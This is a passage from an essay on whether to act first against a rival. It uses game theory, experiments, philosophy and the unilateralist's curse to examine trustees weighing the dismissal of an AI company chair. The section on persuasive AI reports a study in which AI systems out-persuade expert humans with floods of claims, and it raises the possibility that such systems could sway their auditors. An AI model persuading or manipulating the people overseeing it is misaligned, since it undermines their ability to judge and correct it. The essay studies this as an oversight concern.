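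Eisenhower apparently thought deterrence would work. Powell uses the letter to illustrate a different reason for attacking, which is that guarding against an enemy for ever can be a greater burden than trying once to get rid of it. The trustees might feel this way about watching the chair for years. That would give them some reason to dismiss her even if their majority were safe, but in that case they would have plenty of time to warn her first.

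The five-point case at $W = 100$ also assumes that the cost of fighting does not grow with the stakes. Between the first row and the third, the value of the future grows a hundredfold while $c$ stays at 0.5. Powell makes the same observation about Fearon's later model, in which the cost of fighting becomes negligible as the parties give more weight to the future. If fighting instead destroys a fraction of everything that comes afterwards, its cost never becomes negligible. In the last row, the cost is a tenth of the future's value, and the actor would need a fall of more than 10.4 points rather than five. Raising the stakes further hardly lowers this threshold, because at $W = 1{,}000$ and $c = 100$ the fall must still exceed ten points.

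Whether the harm lasts depends on the act. A dismissed chief executive can find another job, but if two governments stop believing each other's assurances about AI, the harm may last for decades. An actor who counts distant generations among the people it would save should also consider the harm its act could do to them.

The same assumption affects how reliable a promise has to be. In the second row, acting first is worth 6.1 to the actor. Suppose an outside body promises the actor 60% of the future, and the actor gets only 20% if that promise fails. Waiting is then at least as good as acting first if the promise has about a 78% chance of holding. The rival would also gain, getting 4.9 on average instead of the 4.4 it would get if the actor acted first. This supports the suggestion in *Demonstrating Restraint* that partial assurances can avert a preventive conflict.

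At $W = 100$, with the same fall from 0.6 to 0.2 and one-off damage of 0.5 from acting first, the promise needs about a 98% chance of holding, which few institutions could offer. If the damage is 10 instead, 74% is enough. So an actor who treats the damage from acting first as small and temporary will tend to conclude that no promise is good enough.

### The rival can reason the same way

The rival may also think about striking first. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described what happens when both sides do, which he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but suspecting that the other is afraid can be enough to make either of them shoot. The householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is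 about to, and the burglar may shoot because he can guess what the householder is thinking.

Powell shows that this is closely related to preventive war. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain his point, a side that holds back lets its opponent strike first, which amounts to a large and rapid shift in power. If fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and both sides care a great deal about the future, bargaining fails once a side's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if it is struck first. This can happen even if neither side is in long-term decline.

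If the chair learns that three trustees accept the argument for acting first, she has a reason to move before Tuesday, even if she never meant to release an untested system. The three would probably take her move as proof that they were right about her. Two safety-minded companies could end up in the same position if each thought the other was reckless. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to states and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one of them develops superintelligence.

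Aggressors can also use premise 1. Powell recounts a meeting in November 1937 at which Hitler said that Germany's relative military strength would peak in 1943–45 and that he was determined to win more territory by then at the latest. He may have sincerely believed that his advantage was temporary, but that belief did not justify using it to take territory.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev also object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves a commitment problem unless it completely destroys one side. If the rival survives, the two still have to bargain, and the rival still cannot bind itself. Altman was dismissed but soon had more support on the board than before. An actor therefore needs to know whether its act would remove the rival for good or only begin a longer conflict with a rival that trusts it even less.

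### Experiments on shifting power

These theories are hard to test on real wars because historians can rarely measure how much a leader cared about the future or what odds he expected. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested Fearon's model in a laboratory with students who played for money. In each pair, one player offered the other a share of a resource worth one dollar. The second player could accept the offer, or reject it and trigger a lottery that gave one of them the whole resource for every remaining round. Rejecting the offer cost each player 20 cents.

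The player who received the offers had a 70% chance of winning this lottery in the first round and only a 30% chance in later rounds, so rejecting the first offer was equivalent to a preventive war. After every round a computer decided whether the pair would continue, with a 70% chance of continuing for 36 students and a 30% chance for another 36. In terms of the two-period model, $W$ was about 2.3 for the first group and 0.43 for the second. Both Fearon's model and the simplified inequality predict that players in the first group should reject any opening offer, while those in the second should accept a good one.

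The students moved in the predicted direction only after they had some experience. In their first run through the game, the two groups rejected opening offers about equally often (54% and 55%). In the second run, the group with the longer expected future rejected 63% and the other group 51%, a difference that could be chance ($p = 0.08$). The gap was much clearer for generous offers of at least 70 cents, which the two groups rejected 61% and 35% of the time, respectively.

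So a longer future made costly conflict more common, whereas in the better-known prisoner's dilemma it often helps people cooperate. But the model was much worse at predicting how often players would fight. Students with the longer expected future accepted more than a third of the offers that, under the model, they should always have rejected, and students with the shorter expected future rejected many that they should have accepted. Another laboratory study, *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), also found that a commitment problem sharply increased conflict.

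These experiments support the claim that people fight more when power is about to shift and nothing can hold the stronger side to its promises. Tingley's players were anonymous and had no contract, court or regulator to turn to, so much of premise 3 was true by design. An actor still has to show that promises are just as hard to enforce in its own situation.

### Experiments on striking first

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) studied fear of attack without any shift in power. They gave two players 1,500 yen and a button each. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, took 1,000 yen from the other player's payoff and disabled the other button. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. Almost half of the players pressed. When only one player in each pair had a working button, and so had no attack to fear, only 1 of 26 pressed it. This suggests that most of the players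 who attacked in the first version did so out of fear rather than spite.

Staying passive is the better choice only if the other player is likely to stay passive too, although Simunovic's thesis on these experiments, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes it as clearly better. If a player cares only about money, and each player is equally likely to be first when both press, pressing earns more on average once the chance that the other will press is above about 18%. Almost half of the players did press, so pressing was the better choice for each individual, and their fear was reasonable mainly because other people were afraid too. Everyone would have earned more if nobody had pressed.

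Fewer people attacked when they had less to lose. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, repeated the game with 176 students, a stake of 1,000 yen and a possible loss of 500, and only 19% pressed the button. By the same calculation, pressing would have paid only if more than a third of the others pressed, so this time attacking was a mistake on average.

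Later versions of the experiment complicate the explanation by fear. *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* reports that 57% struck when both players could, but 32% also struck when the other player was harmless, which fear cannot explain. In the first experiment with groups in Song's *Preemptive Strikes or not* (2023), a threat made people more afraid without changing how they behaved. It did affect behaviour in two later experiments that gave the groups punishments or leaders. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) compared individuals with groups of three. They expected people to strike most often against a group, but groups facing a single person struck most often. OpenAI's four directors and the three trustees were also groups facing one person, so they might do well to ask whether being in a group had made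 striking first feel easier.

Two of the follow-up studies added a second button that protected the player without harming anyone. In *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, only 13% of participants with this option chose to harm a threatening opponent, while 46% chose protection and the rest waited. *War or Peace?*, which had American, Chinese and Japanese participants, found that in each country most of those who had struck first switched to the protective button once they had one. Pairs with a history of national hostility switched less readily, but even among Japanese participants facing Chinese ones, only 24% still chose to attack.

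A four-vote rule for releases could work something like a protective button for the trustees. They would have to pass it while they still have three votes, and require four votes to change it. If the chair then won over their colleague, she would have three votes but would still need to persuade another trustee before releasing anything.

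## Fear of manipulation as a reason not to wait or listen

A four-vote rule would protect the trustees if the chair won over one of them, but not if she won over two. It also would not reassure a trustee who distrusts his own judgement. Premise 4 covers all these worries about the actor's judgement, information or votes.

People often fail to distinguish these dangers. When Ilya Sutskever feared that Altman would make the board's discussions disappear, he could have meant that Altman would push a director out, mislead the directors about the facts, or persuade them to change their minds. Only the last gives much reason to refuse to listen to him.

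### Losing the vote, the facts or one's judgement

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) retells a story about a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic. When the admitting officer refuses, the man says he will climb a water tower and make a scene, and then he does. The police talk him down, take him for a suicide risk and bring him back, and the clinic admits him. He tricked the police but not the admitting officer, who had heard the plan from him and had no practical way left to refuse. Noggle calls the manipulation of the police psychological and that of the officer situational. Some situational tactics work without changing anybody's decision, such as redrawing electoral districts or putting a series of votes in a convenient order.

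A chair who moves a meeting to a week when her critics are abroad is using a situational tactic. The trustees can respond by changing the rules, or by voting while they still have enough votes. Fear of such tactics may even justify giving her no notice on Monday, if she could use it to cancel Tuesday's meeting. But it gives them no reason to refuse to hear her at the meeting, just before they vote.

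The chair might instead feed the trustees false information, for example by giving their colleague doctored test results. Refusing to speak to her would not solve this, because they would still depend on what somebody told them. They need more sources, such as the raw results, the engineers who ran the tests, or an outside laboratory that could repeat them. OpenAI's directors acted in secret, which shut out Altman's version of events but left them dependent on their main source's version. If a rival controls all the information, waiting can leave the actor knowing less each month. Even then, the actor can demand independent access before acting and see whether the rival refuses.

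The third fear is that the rival will talk the actor out of a sound judgement, even if every fact she mentions is true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Noggle lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulation, including charm, guilt trips, nagging and playing on someone's fears. Philosophers disagree about what these have in common. Some define manipulation as influence that the target does not notice, others as trickery that leaves the target with faulty beliefs or emotions, and others as pressure that falls short of coercion. Noggle gives counterexamples to each definition: nagging is not hidden, peer pressure need not trick anyone, and misdirection need not involve pressure.

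This disagreement matters in practice because a warning alone may defeat an influence that works only while nobody notices it. A warning helps much less against guilt or nagging, which people often recognise and give in to anyway. If the trustees expect the chair to pressure their colleague, they would do better to send someone with the colleague or vote by secret ballot.

It can also be hard to say whether a conversation would be manipulative. Suppose the chair introduces the trustees' colleague to patients whom the company's untested system might help. She would be appealing to his emotions, but Noggle points out that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking do this too, and they are not obviously manipulative. On the philosopher Claudia Mills's account, a manipulator knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones. If the chair sincerely believes the system is safe, she is not manipulating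 anyone in this sense, even if her arguments are bad. They might still convince the colleague of something false, so the trustees would want someone to check them whether or not she is sincere.

Noggle's list also includes making a person doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice. Two trustees who tell the third that he is too weak to listen to the chair, and should vote with them on Tuesday, come close to doing this themselves. He did admit that he finds the chair hard to resist, so the doubt is partly his own.

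### Tying oneself to the mast

People who expect to judge badly later can sensibly limit their choices now. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The political theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979).

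People do the same thing when they limit how much money they take to a bar, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*. Such foreseen lapses in judgment are an exception to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that, roughly, if I expect to believe something later, I should believe it now. The principle is plausible because people usually know more later. So if the colleague expects to come back from the trip trusting the chair, he should normally treat that as a reason to trust her now. To reject this reasoning, he has to think that a week with her would impair his judgment, as drinking does, more than it would inform him.

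The story of Ulysses supports less than it seems to. The goddess Circe had told him what the song would do, so he wasn't guessing. He bore the discomfort himself, and his crew untied him once they were out of danger. On Tuesday the trustees would restrain the chair instead of themselves, perhaps permanently, because of a prediction.

Ulysses also listened to the song, and the ropes only stopped him from acting on it. The colleague could likewise hear everything the chair has to say if he agreed, before he leaves, not to change his vote until he has been back for a month and has given the other two his reasons in writing. He might break a private promise, so the trustees would be safer making the delay a rule of the trust.

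Any form of self-binding protects an earlier judgement from a later one. That is good if the earlier judgement is better, but a person who is already sure of something will nearly always think the earlier judgement is better.

### The dogmatism paradox

The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this problem into a paradox in a 1972 lecture. Applied to the chair, his argument is:

1. I know that the chair is dangerous.
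2. If she is dangerous, any evidence that she is safe is misleading.
3. So I know that any evidence that she is safe is misleading.
4. If I accept misleading evidence, I will lose a true belief or gain a false one, and I want above all to avoid that.
5. So I should resolve now to let no such evidence influence me.

Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion would allow anyone who knows something to stop listening to objections. This looks silly in a more ordinary case. Suppose I know that my car is in the car park, and my reliable colleague Doug tells me he saw a car just like mine being towed away. By Kripke's reasoning, I can dismiss his report, then a call from the towing company, and then the empty space where I left the car.

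Gilbert Harman, another philosopher, replied that new evidence can change what I know. Before Doug spoke, I knew that any such report would be misleading. After he speaks, I may no longer know where my car is, so I can no longer dismiss what he says. Most philosophers who work on knowledge have accepted Harman's reply. But Kripke pointed out that a quick-thinking dogmatist can still take steps beforehand to avoid ever receiving the evidence. The trustees would be doing this if they dismissed the chair on Tuesday to avoid hearing her.

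*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) accepts much of Kripke's conclusion. If a belief is true, and a person wants only to keep true beliefs and avoid false ones, then ignoring the evidence against it does no harm. An airport guard who really knows that a passenger is unarmed can let him through without a search. Kripke later added that the dogmatic strategy is sometimes rational. In an example from the 2016 paper, a man must jump from a burning building and thinks he can do it only if he believes he has the nerve, so he sensibly avoids thinking about the height.

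These examples don't help the trustees much. The man's belief helps him to jump, but the trustees' belief that the chair is dangerous doesn't make her dangerous. The guard is fine as long as he knows that the passenger is unarmed. If he is merely confident, he will sometimes let an armed passenger through, and he can't tell when. The 2016 paper concedes that dogmatism is a poor general strategy because many of our beliefs are false. The trustees only think that the chair is probably dangerous, so they can't even claim the first step of Kripke's argument.

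A milder form of dogmatism is easier to defend. Strong evidence can show that weaker evidence is misleading. If three independent engineers had shown the trustees results from failed safety tests, the trustees could reasonably give little weight to a smooth explanation from the chair, though they would still be considering it.

### When listening helps

Suppose the trustees are 80% sure that the chair is dangerous. They ask her to explain herself, and an innocent chair would sound convincing 90% of the time. If a dangerous chair would sound convincing just as often, they learn nothing from her answer and should remain 80% sure whatever she says.

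If a dangerous chair would sound convincing only 30% of the time, a convincing answer should lower their belief to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 57\%.$$

An unconvincing answer should raise the trustees' suspicion of her to about 97%, so listening can strengthen the case against her as well as weaken it. The chance of an unconvincing answer here is 58%, so listening is more likely to raise their suspicion than to lower it.

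If the trustees weigh her answer correctly, the only drawbacks of asking for it are the time it takes and any warning it gives her. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in general, gathering evidence maximises expected value as long as the drawbacks of gathering it are negligible. The case for not listening therefore depends on those drawbacks, or on the trustees expecting to misjudge what they hear.

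If dismissing an innocent chair is as bad as keeping a dangerous one, the trustees should dismiss the chair whenever they think she is more than 50% likely to be dangerous.

| What the trustees do | Chance that a dangerous chair sounds convincing | Belief after a convincing answer | Belief after an unconvincing answer | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without asking | n/a | n/a | n/a | 20% |
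| Ask, and weigh the answer correctly | 90% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Ask, and weigh the answer correctly | 30% | 57% | 97% | 20% |
| Ask, and give in to any convincing answer | 30% | n/a | n/a | 26% |
| Ask, and give in to any convincing answer | 90% | n/a | n/a | 74% |
| Ask through an outside examiner | 10% | 31% | 97% | 10% |

The fifth row describes the situation people who accept premise 4 have in mind. The chair is brilliant at sounding innocent, and the trustees know this but will give in anyway. The trustees would then decide wrongly nearly three-quarters of the time, so it would be much better not to ask.

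But the trustees could also have someone else question the chair. In the last row, an outside examiner with access to the company's records catches most of the false answers, so a dangerous chair gets through only 10% of the time. The chance of a wrong decision is then half what it would be if the trustees voted without asking. Written answers might also help, because a reader can check them against the records and doesn't have to respond with the chair in the room. The examiner must be someone the chair cannot charm, and must be able to do the work before the trustees lose their majority.

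A hearing is less likely to change the decision when the feared harm is greater. If keeping a dangerous chair is three times as bad as dismissing an innocent one, the trustees should dismiss her whenever they are more than 25% sure she is dangerous. A convincing answer to the examiner would lower their estimate to only 31%, so they should still dismiss her. If she then passed a second, independent check equally well, their estimate would fall to about 5%, and they should keep her. People who fear a catastrophe may therefore need more checks before they can safely change their minds, and these take time. Without those checks, whether they are right to act depends almost entirely on whether their original estimate (80% in this example) was reasonable, and people readily believe forecasts that suit their own interests.

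### Evidence on persuasive AI

An AI system might soon help the chair with her answers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people who had strong reasons to argue well. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which the AI systems and people tried to persuade 6,923 participants across 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

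In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a person or an AI system, without being told which, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Compared with that group, the AI persuaders moved opinions by about 13 points. Ordinary participants moved them by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours each.

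Forty-three of the debaters came back after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

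The AI's lead seems to come mainly from the speed and length of its messages. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

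These results make the trustees' fear more reasonable, but they also suggest that requiring written answers would not be enough, since all of these conversations were in writing. The trustees would also need to limit the length of the chair's answers and give someone enough time to check every claim. Even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a coached champion debater, so limits on speed and length would reduce the danger without removing it.

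An average shift of 13 points is large for a short chat, but far from mind control. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. Before a release that nobody can undo, the trustees could require a second vote some months after the first. But the study didn't measure how opinions changed over the first days or weeks, so the trustees can't use it to decide how long to wait. A rival could also keep talking to them in the meantime.

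The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about public policy or a small donation. A trustee deciding whether to remove a chair he knows well is in a very different position, and the researchers warn that AI's lead may not hold against persuaders the audience already trusts. They also did not test speech or meetings in person, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of a week abroad with a charming colleague. The results are more relevant if the rival is an AI system that can hold text conversations with the people overseeing it. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that such systems could sway their auditors.

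If the chair uses a persuasive AI to draft her answers, they will sound convincing whether or not she is dangerous, so the trustees should stay near 80% after reading them, as in the second row of the table. A safety test that an outside laboratory had repeated would still be as informative as before. The trustees should therefore give less weight to how well anyone argues and more to evidence that is hard to fake. This applies to their own allies too, since a trustee could as easily use an AI to argue that the chair is dangerous.

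### Principles for people who may be misled

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years on teams preparing for AI systems smarter than the people supervising them. After resigning, he wrote *Principles for the AGI Race*, in which he asks what could guide him to the right choice even if he were biased, misinformed or deliberately manipulated. His answer is to follow rules that would still work reasonably well if he turned out to be wrong, instead of choosing whatever seems best at the time.

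He gives eight principles. Two are for people making high-risk decisions, who should seek authority as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow and not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Four are for people in a race, who should decide in advance when they would stop, keep accurate information about how close the race is, weigh how bad it would be for the opponent to win, and seriously attempt alternatives. The last two are to withhold power from people or structures that nobody can hold accountable, and to notice when you can no longer uphold your own principles.

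Saunders was thinking mainly of companies and countries building AI, but he defines racing more broadly. He writes that people are racing when they justify an otherwise bad act by claiming that the world is better off if they win than if someone else does. Anyone who uses the argument for acting first is racing in this sense.

His principles leave some room for secrecy, but he does not accept a general fear of leaks to enemies as a reason for it. He wants a specific account of the threat, based on current intelligence. The trustees would have to explain what the chair could do with a day's notice. He also suggests asking for advice about hypothetical situations before they arise, which would let the trustees consult someone such as a retired judge without revealing their plan.

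Saunders wants independent people to review the case for any risky decision, or at least someone with no conflict of interest to be involved. He includes decisions by people who work on safety, because he thinks those who have spent a lot of time building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its risks. He also wants the benefits to exceed the downsides by a wide margin, perhaps ten to one, to allow for errors in the calculation. When he ranks the kinds of evidence that a system is safe, an argument that nobody independent has examined comes second to last, just above "vibes". By that standard, a case for dismissal that only the three trustees have seen would be very weak.

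He argues that people who never try to negotiate because they expect it to fail make their own prediction come true. He thinks trying has small downsides compared with racing. That is less obvious for the trustees, since trying to negotiate could alert the chair and lose them their majority. They could reduce this risk by passing the four-vote rule first and negotiating afterwards.

Saunders's warning signs that a person can no longer uphold these principles include being kept uninformed, being cut off from power, and seeing bad decisions go uncorrected. He admits that it is hard to know what to do then, but thinks the safest default is to leave. He left OpenAI himself after he proposed changes and felt that those in power ignored him. He had also lost trust in the old board's ability to govern and in the leadership's good faith.

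Leaving protects a person from further manipulation and can be done without deception or surprise. But it can remove the people most likely to object. Saunders says that many, perhaps all, of the employees who had argued alongside him against releasing the most dangerous category of systems later left OpenAI. The loss is greater when the person leaving has a vote. If one of the three trustees resigned, the board would be split two against two, and the chair would need only one friendly replacement to control it.

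## Whether the actor's forecast can be trusted

The trustees began 80% sure that the chair is dangerous. Premise 2 also requires that she be likely to gain control and to use it much worse than whoever would otherwise have it. Nobody can check this forecast before Tuesday, but the trustees can ask how often people in their position are wrong, and whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate the threat.

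### The unilateralist's curse

When several people can each take the same action, the one who judges it most favorably is the most likely to take it. Bostrom and colleagues call the result the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, any one of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one expects it to do more good than harm and releases the particles, which cools the planet for everyone.

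Something similar happens at auctions, where the winner often pays too much. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else at the auction, possibly every other interested person in the world, thought the item was worth less than the winner paid.

Suppose an act has a true value $V$, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Each of $N$ actors estimates $V$ with an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If each has a chance $p$ of wrongly favouring a harmful act, the chance that at least one of them does it is

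$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

If $V$ is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an actor favours the act only when her error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor favours it is 58% with five actors and 97% with twenty.

The actors in this model all want what is best for everyone, and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. Good intentions therefore don't protect an actor from the curse. She also may not know how many others considered the same act and decided against it, since they left nothing for her to notice.

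The curse becomes a bigger problem as more people or organisations are able to act alone. Dismissing the chair takes three votes out of five, so the most alarmed trustee can't do it by himself. But hundreds of employees might each be able to leak a company's secrets, and several states might each be able to attack a data centre.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They suggest several ways to do this, which require different amounts of communication.

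The most thorough remedy is to share evidence and reasoning. If the five actors pooled what they knew and relied on their average estimate, the chance of the harmful act would fall from 58% to about 1%. But an actor may not know who the others are, or the information may itself be dangerous, such as the recipe for a virus. An actor who accepts premise 4 will also worry that the rival will learn what is shared. People sometimes still disagree after sharing everything they know.

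The actors can vote on whether to act. A majority of five independent actors would approve the harmful act only about 3% of the time, because one badly wrong estimate can't decide the result. If a vote is impossible, an actor can imagine one and act only if she thinks most of the others would agree. This helps less, since people tend to overestimate how many others share their views.

It is also unclear who should take part in a vote. If only those able to do the act can vote, the vote leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the act was a bad idea. A vote among companies building advanced AI, for example, would leave out researchers who refused to build it. But it seems unfair to give a vote to someone who plans to go ahead whatever the result.

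Another remedy is to defer to existing laws, customs or officials. Even letting the tallest actor decide would reduce the chance of the harmful act to 16%, because only one person's errors would matter. Bostrom and colleagues don't expect anyone to adopt that rule, but it shows that a group can benefit from deferring to someone with no special wisdom.

An actor who can't communicate with the others can still correct her own estimate. She should ask what the act would be worth if everyone else able to do it had decided against it. In one version of the model, the values of possible acts vary around zero about as much as the errors do. Each actor should then require an estimate of at least 0.54 before acting if there are two of them, and about 1 if there are four.

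With four actors, this correction cuts the chance of a harmful act worth −1 from about 50% to 9%. If the act is worth +1 instead, someone still does it 94% of the time, so the group loses little by being careful. The LessWrong essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that the curse doesn't apply to all agents as such, and these numbers support it. Real actors can't calculate a threshold like this because they don't know the size of their errors or what rule others are following, but they can at least ask what they know that the people who held back did not.

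### Shared errors, vetoes and people who decide alone

All these figures assume that the actors make independent errors, but in practice they read the same news and talk to the same colleagues. If five actors always made the same error, they would all wrongly favour the harmful act together, 16% of the time. The curse would disappear, but voting would no longer help either.

A shared bias is worse. In the last column of the table, everyone overestimates the act's value by half a point, in addition to making independent errors.

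| How the decision is made | Chance of the harmful act, no shared bias | Chance with a shared bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One actor decides | 16% | 31% |
| Any one of five can act | 58% | 84% |
| A majority of five must agree | 3% | 17% |
| Five pool their evidence | 1% | 13% |

Four of OpenAI's directors voted to dismiss Altman, but they relied partly on a memo that drew mostly on one person's information. Their votes were therefore weaker evidence than four independent estimates would have been. Similarly, if the three trustees all heard about the untested system from the same engineer, their agreement adds little evidence that they are right.

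The curse also applies when one person can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr, who could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. If five people each hold a veto over an act worth +1, at least one will wrongly use it 58% of the time. Refusing to act because someone might disagree is therefore not automatically safe.

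The trustees' four-vote rule has this problem to some extent, because any two of them could block a release. In the model without a shared bias, the rule would let through a harmful release worth −1 about 0.3% of the time and block a good release worth +1 about 18% of the time. Under simple majority voting, both rates would be 3%. The four-vote rule is a good trade-off if a bad release could be catastrophic and a good one can wait for more tests, but a poor one if every release carries only ordinary risks.

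Some people have the job of deciding alone. A safety officer with the power to halt a dangerous test doesn't need her colleagues' agreement, and waiting for it would largely defeat the purpose of her role. Her acting alone is consistent with deferring to institutions, because an institution gave her that power. But it doesn't extend to deleting the model or sending it to a newspaper.

History provides a broader objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether their principle would have made history go better, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the idea, emphasizes this admission.

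"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. One failure was Thomas Austin's decision to import a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. The paper also suggests that past societies were often too deferential, so the curse may have helped offset that deference. This second point seems right to me for organisations where people are afraid to speak up, but it is less reassuring about competing AI companies, which already reward people for moving first.

 

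### Believing that one's own power is good for everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, gives a reason to expect people to overestimate how well they would use power. His 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means* argues that humans evolved in groups where power helped people to leave descendants. Someone who sincerely believed he would rule better than the current leaders could win support more easily than an obvious schemer. Once he was in power, other impulses could still lead him to look after himself.

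If this is true, people will tend to believe sincerely that their taking power would benefit everyone, whether or not it would. Yudkowsky concludes that people should not cheat to seize power for the good of the group, even when the group seems likely to benefit.

The trustees' conviction would then be weak evidence. Suppose that taking control is best in 20% of cases like theirs, and that people become convinced of this in 90% of those cases but also in 60% of the others. Becoming convinced should then raise the trustees' estimate of the probability that taking control is best only from 20% to 27%.

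Psychologists have good evidence for part of this argument. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked pairs of people to settle a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. When participants knew which side they were on before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side seems to have changed how they read the evidence. In a 2017 study by Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay, nearly everyone rated their own morality implausibly high compared with the average person's.

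The evidence about power itself is more mixed. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported in 2012 that feeling powerful made people more selfish if morality mattered little to their identity, but less selfish if it mattered a lot. Tappin and McKay's result suggests that safety-minded actors are poor judges of which group they belong to. These studies support Yudkowsky's warning better than his evolutionary explanation for it, which none of them tests. None involved anything like control of an AI company.

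The warning applies to the chair as well. Her promise to use control wisely, even if sincere, shouldn't reassure the trustees much, so Yudkowsky's argument gives some support to premise 2. But premise 2 is a comparison, so the trustees have to apply the same doubt to themselves. They could ask whether they would still want to dismiss her if none of them could take her place or choose her successor.

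Self-interest can also favour doing nothing. A trustee who votes against the chair may lose friends or a salary, and an employee with valuable shares has a reason to think everything is fine. An actor should look at what she personally stands to gain or lose before deciding which way her forecast is likely to be biased.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat had no obvious wish for power, but he still came to think he had misjudged both Germany and the United States. In 1939 he realised that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and shared his idea with other scientists. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off Britain's atomic bomb project by doing so. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat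 and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Fear of a rival had led him to think too little about what his own side would do. Founders of new AI companies have acted on similar forecasts.

### What Russell and von Neumann proposed

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Its advantage was certain to shrink, as in the model of declining power. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann thought about using it while it lasted.

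Russell wanted a world government with enough military force to prevent wars, and saw the Soviet Union as the main obstacle. In an October 1945 article, he proposed that the United States lead a confederation and press the Soviet Union to join. If it still refused after time for "mature consideration", he wrote, war would be justified, and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". He later wanted to threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

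Scholars disagree about what to call this. Lackey argues in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"* that Russell called for preventive war. Perkins thinks Russell supported a form of it, but that Russell believed his policy would not require any fighting. Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell publicly proposed only a conditional threat, meant to prevent war.

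Russell later gave conflicting accounts of whether he had supported preventive war. In 1953 he said the story that he had supported it was a Communist invention. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated it, he answered, according to The Spectator (1996), "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He explained that he had wanted to put pressure on the Soviet Union, and that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

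Blitz seems right about most of the public statements. A conditional threat warns the rival and gives it a way to avoid the attack. Russell's public plan was coercive but did not depend on surprise, so he had not fully accepted premise 3.

His private letters were bleaker. In September 1945 he told his friend Gamel Brenan that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. In May 1948, the month before the Soviet blockade of Berlin began, he wrote to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist, that a war would be worthwhile even if western Europe was "lost to civilization for centuries".

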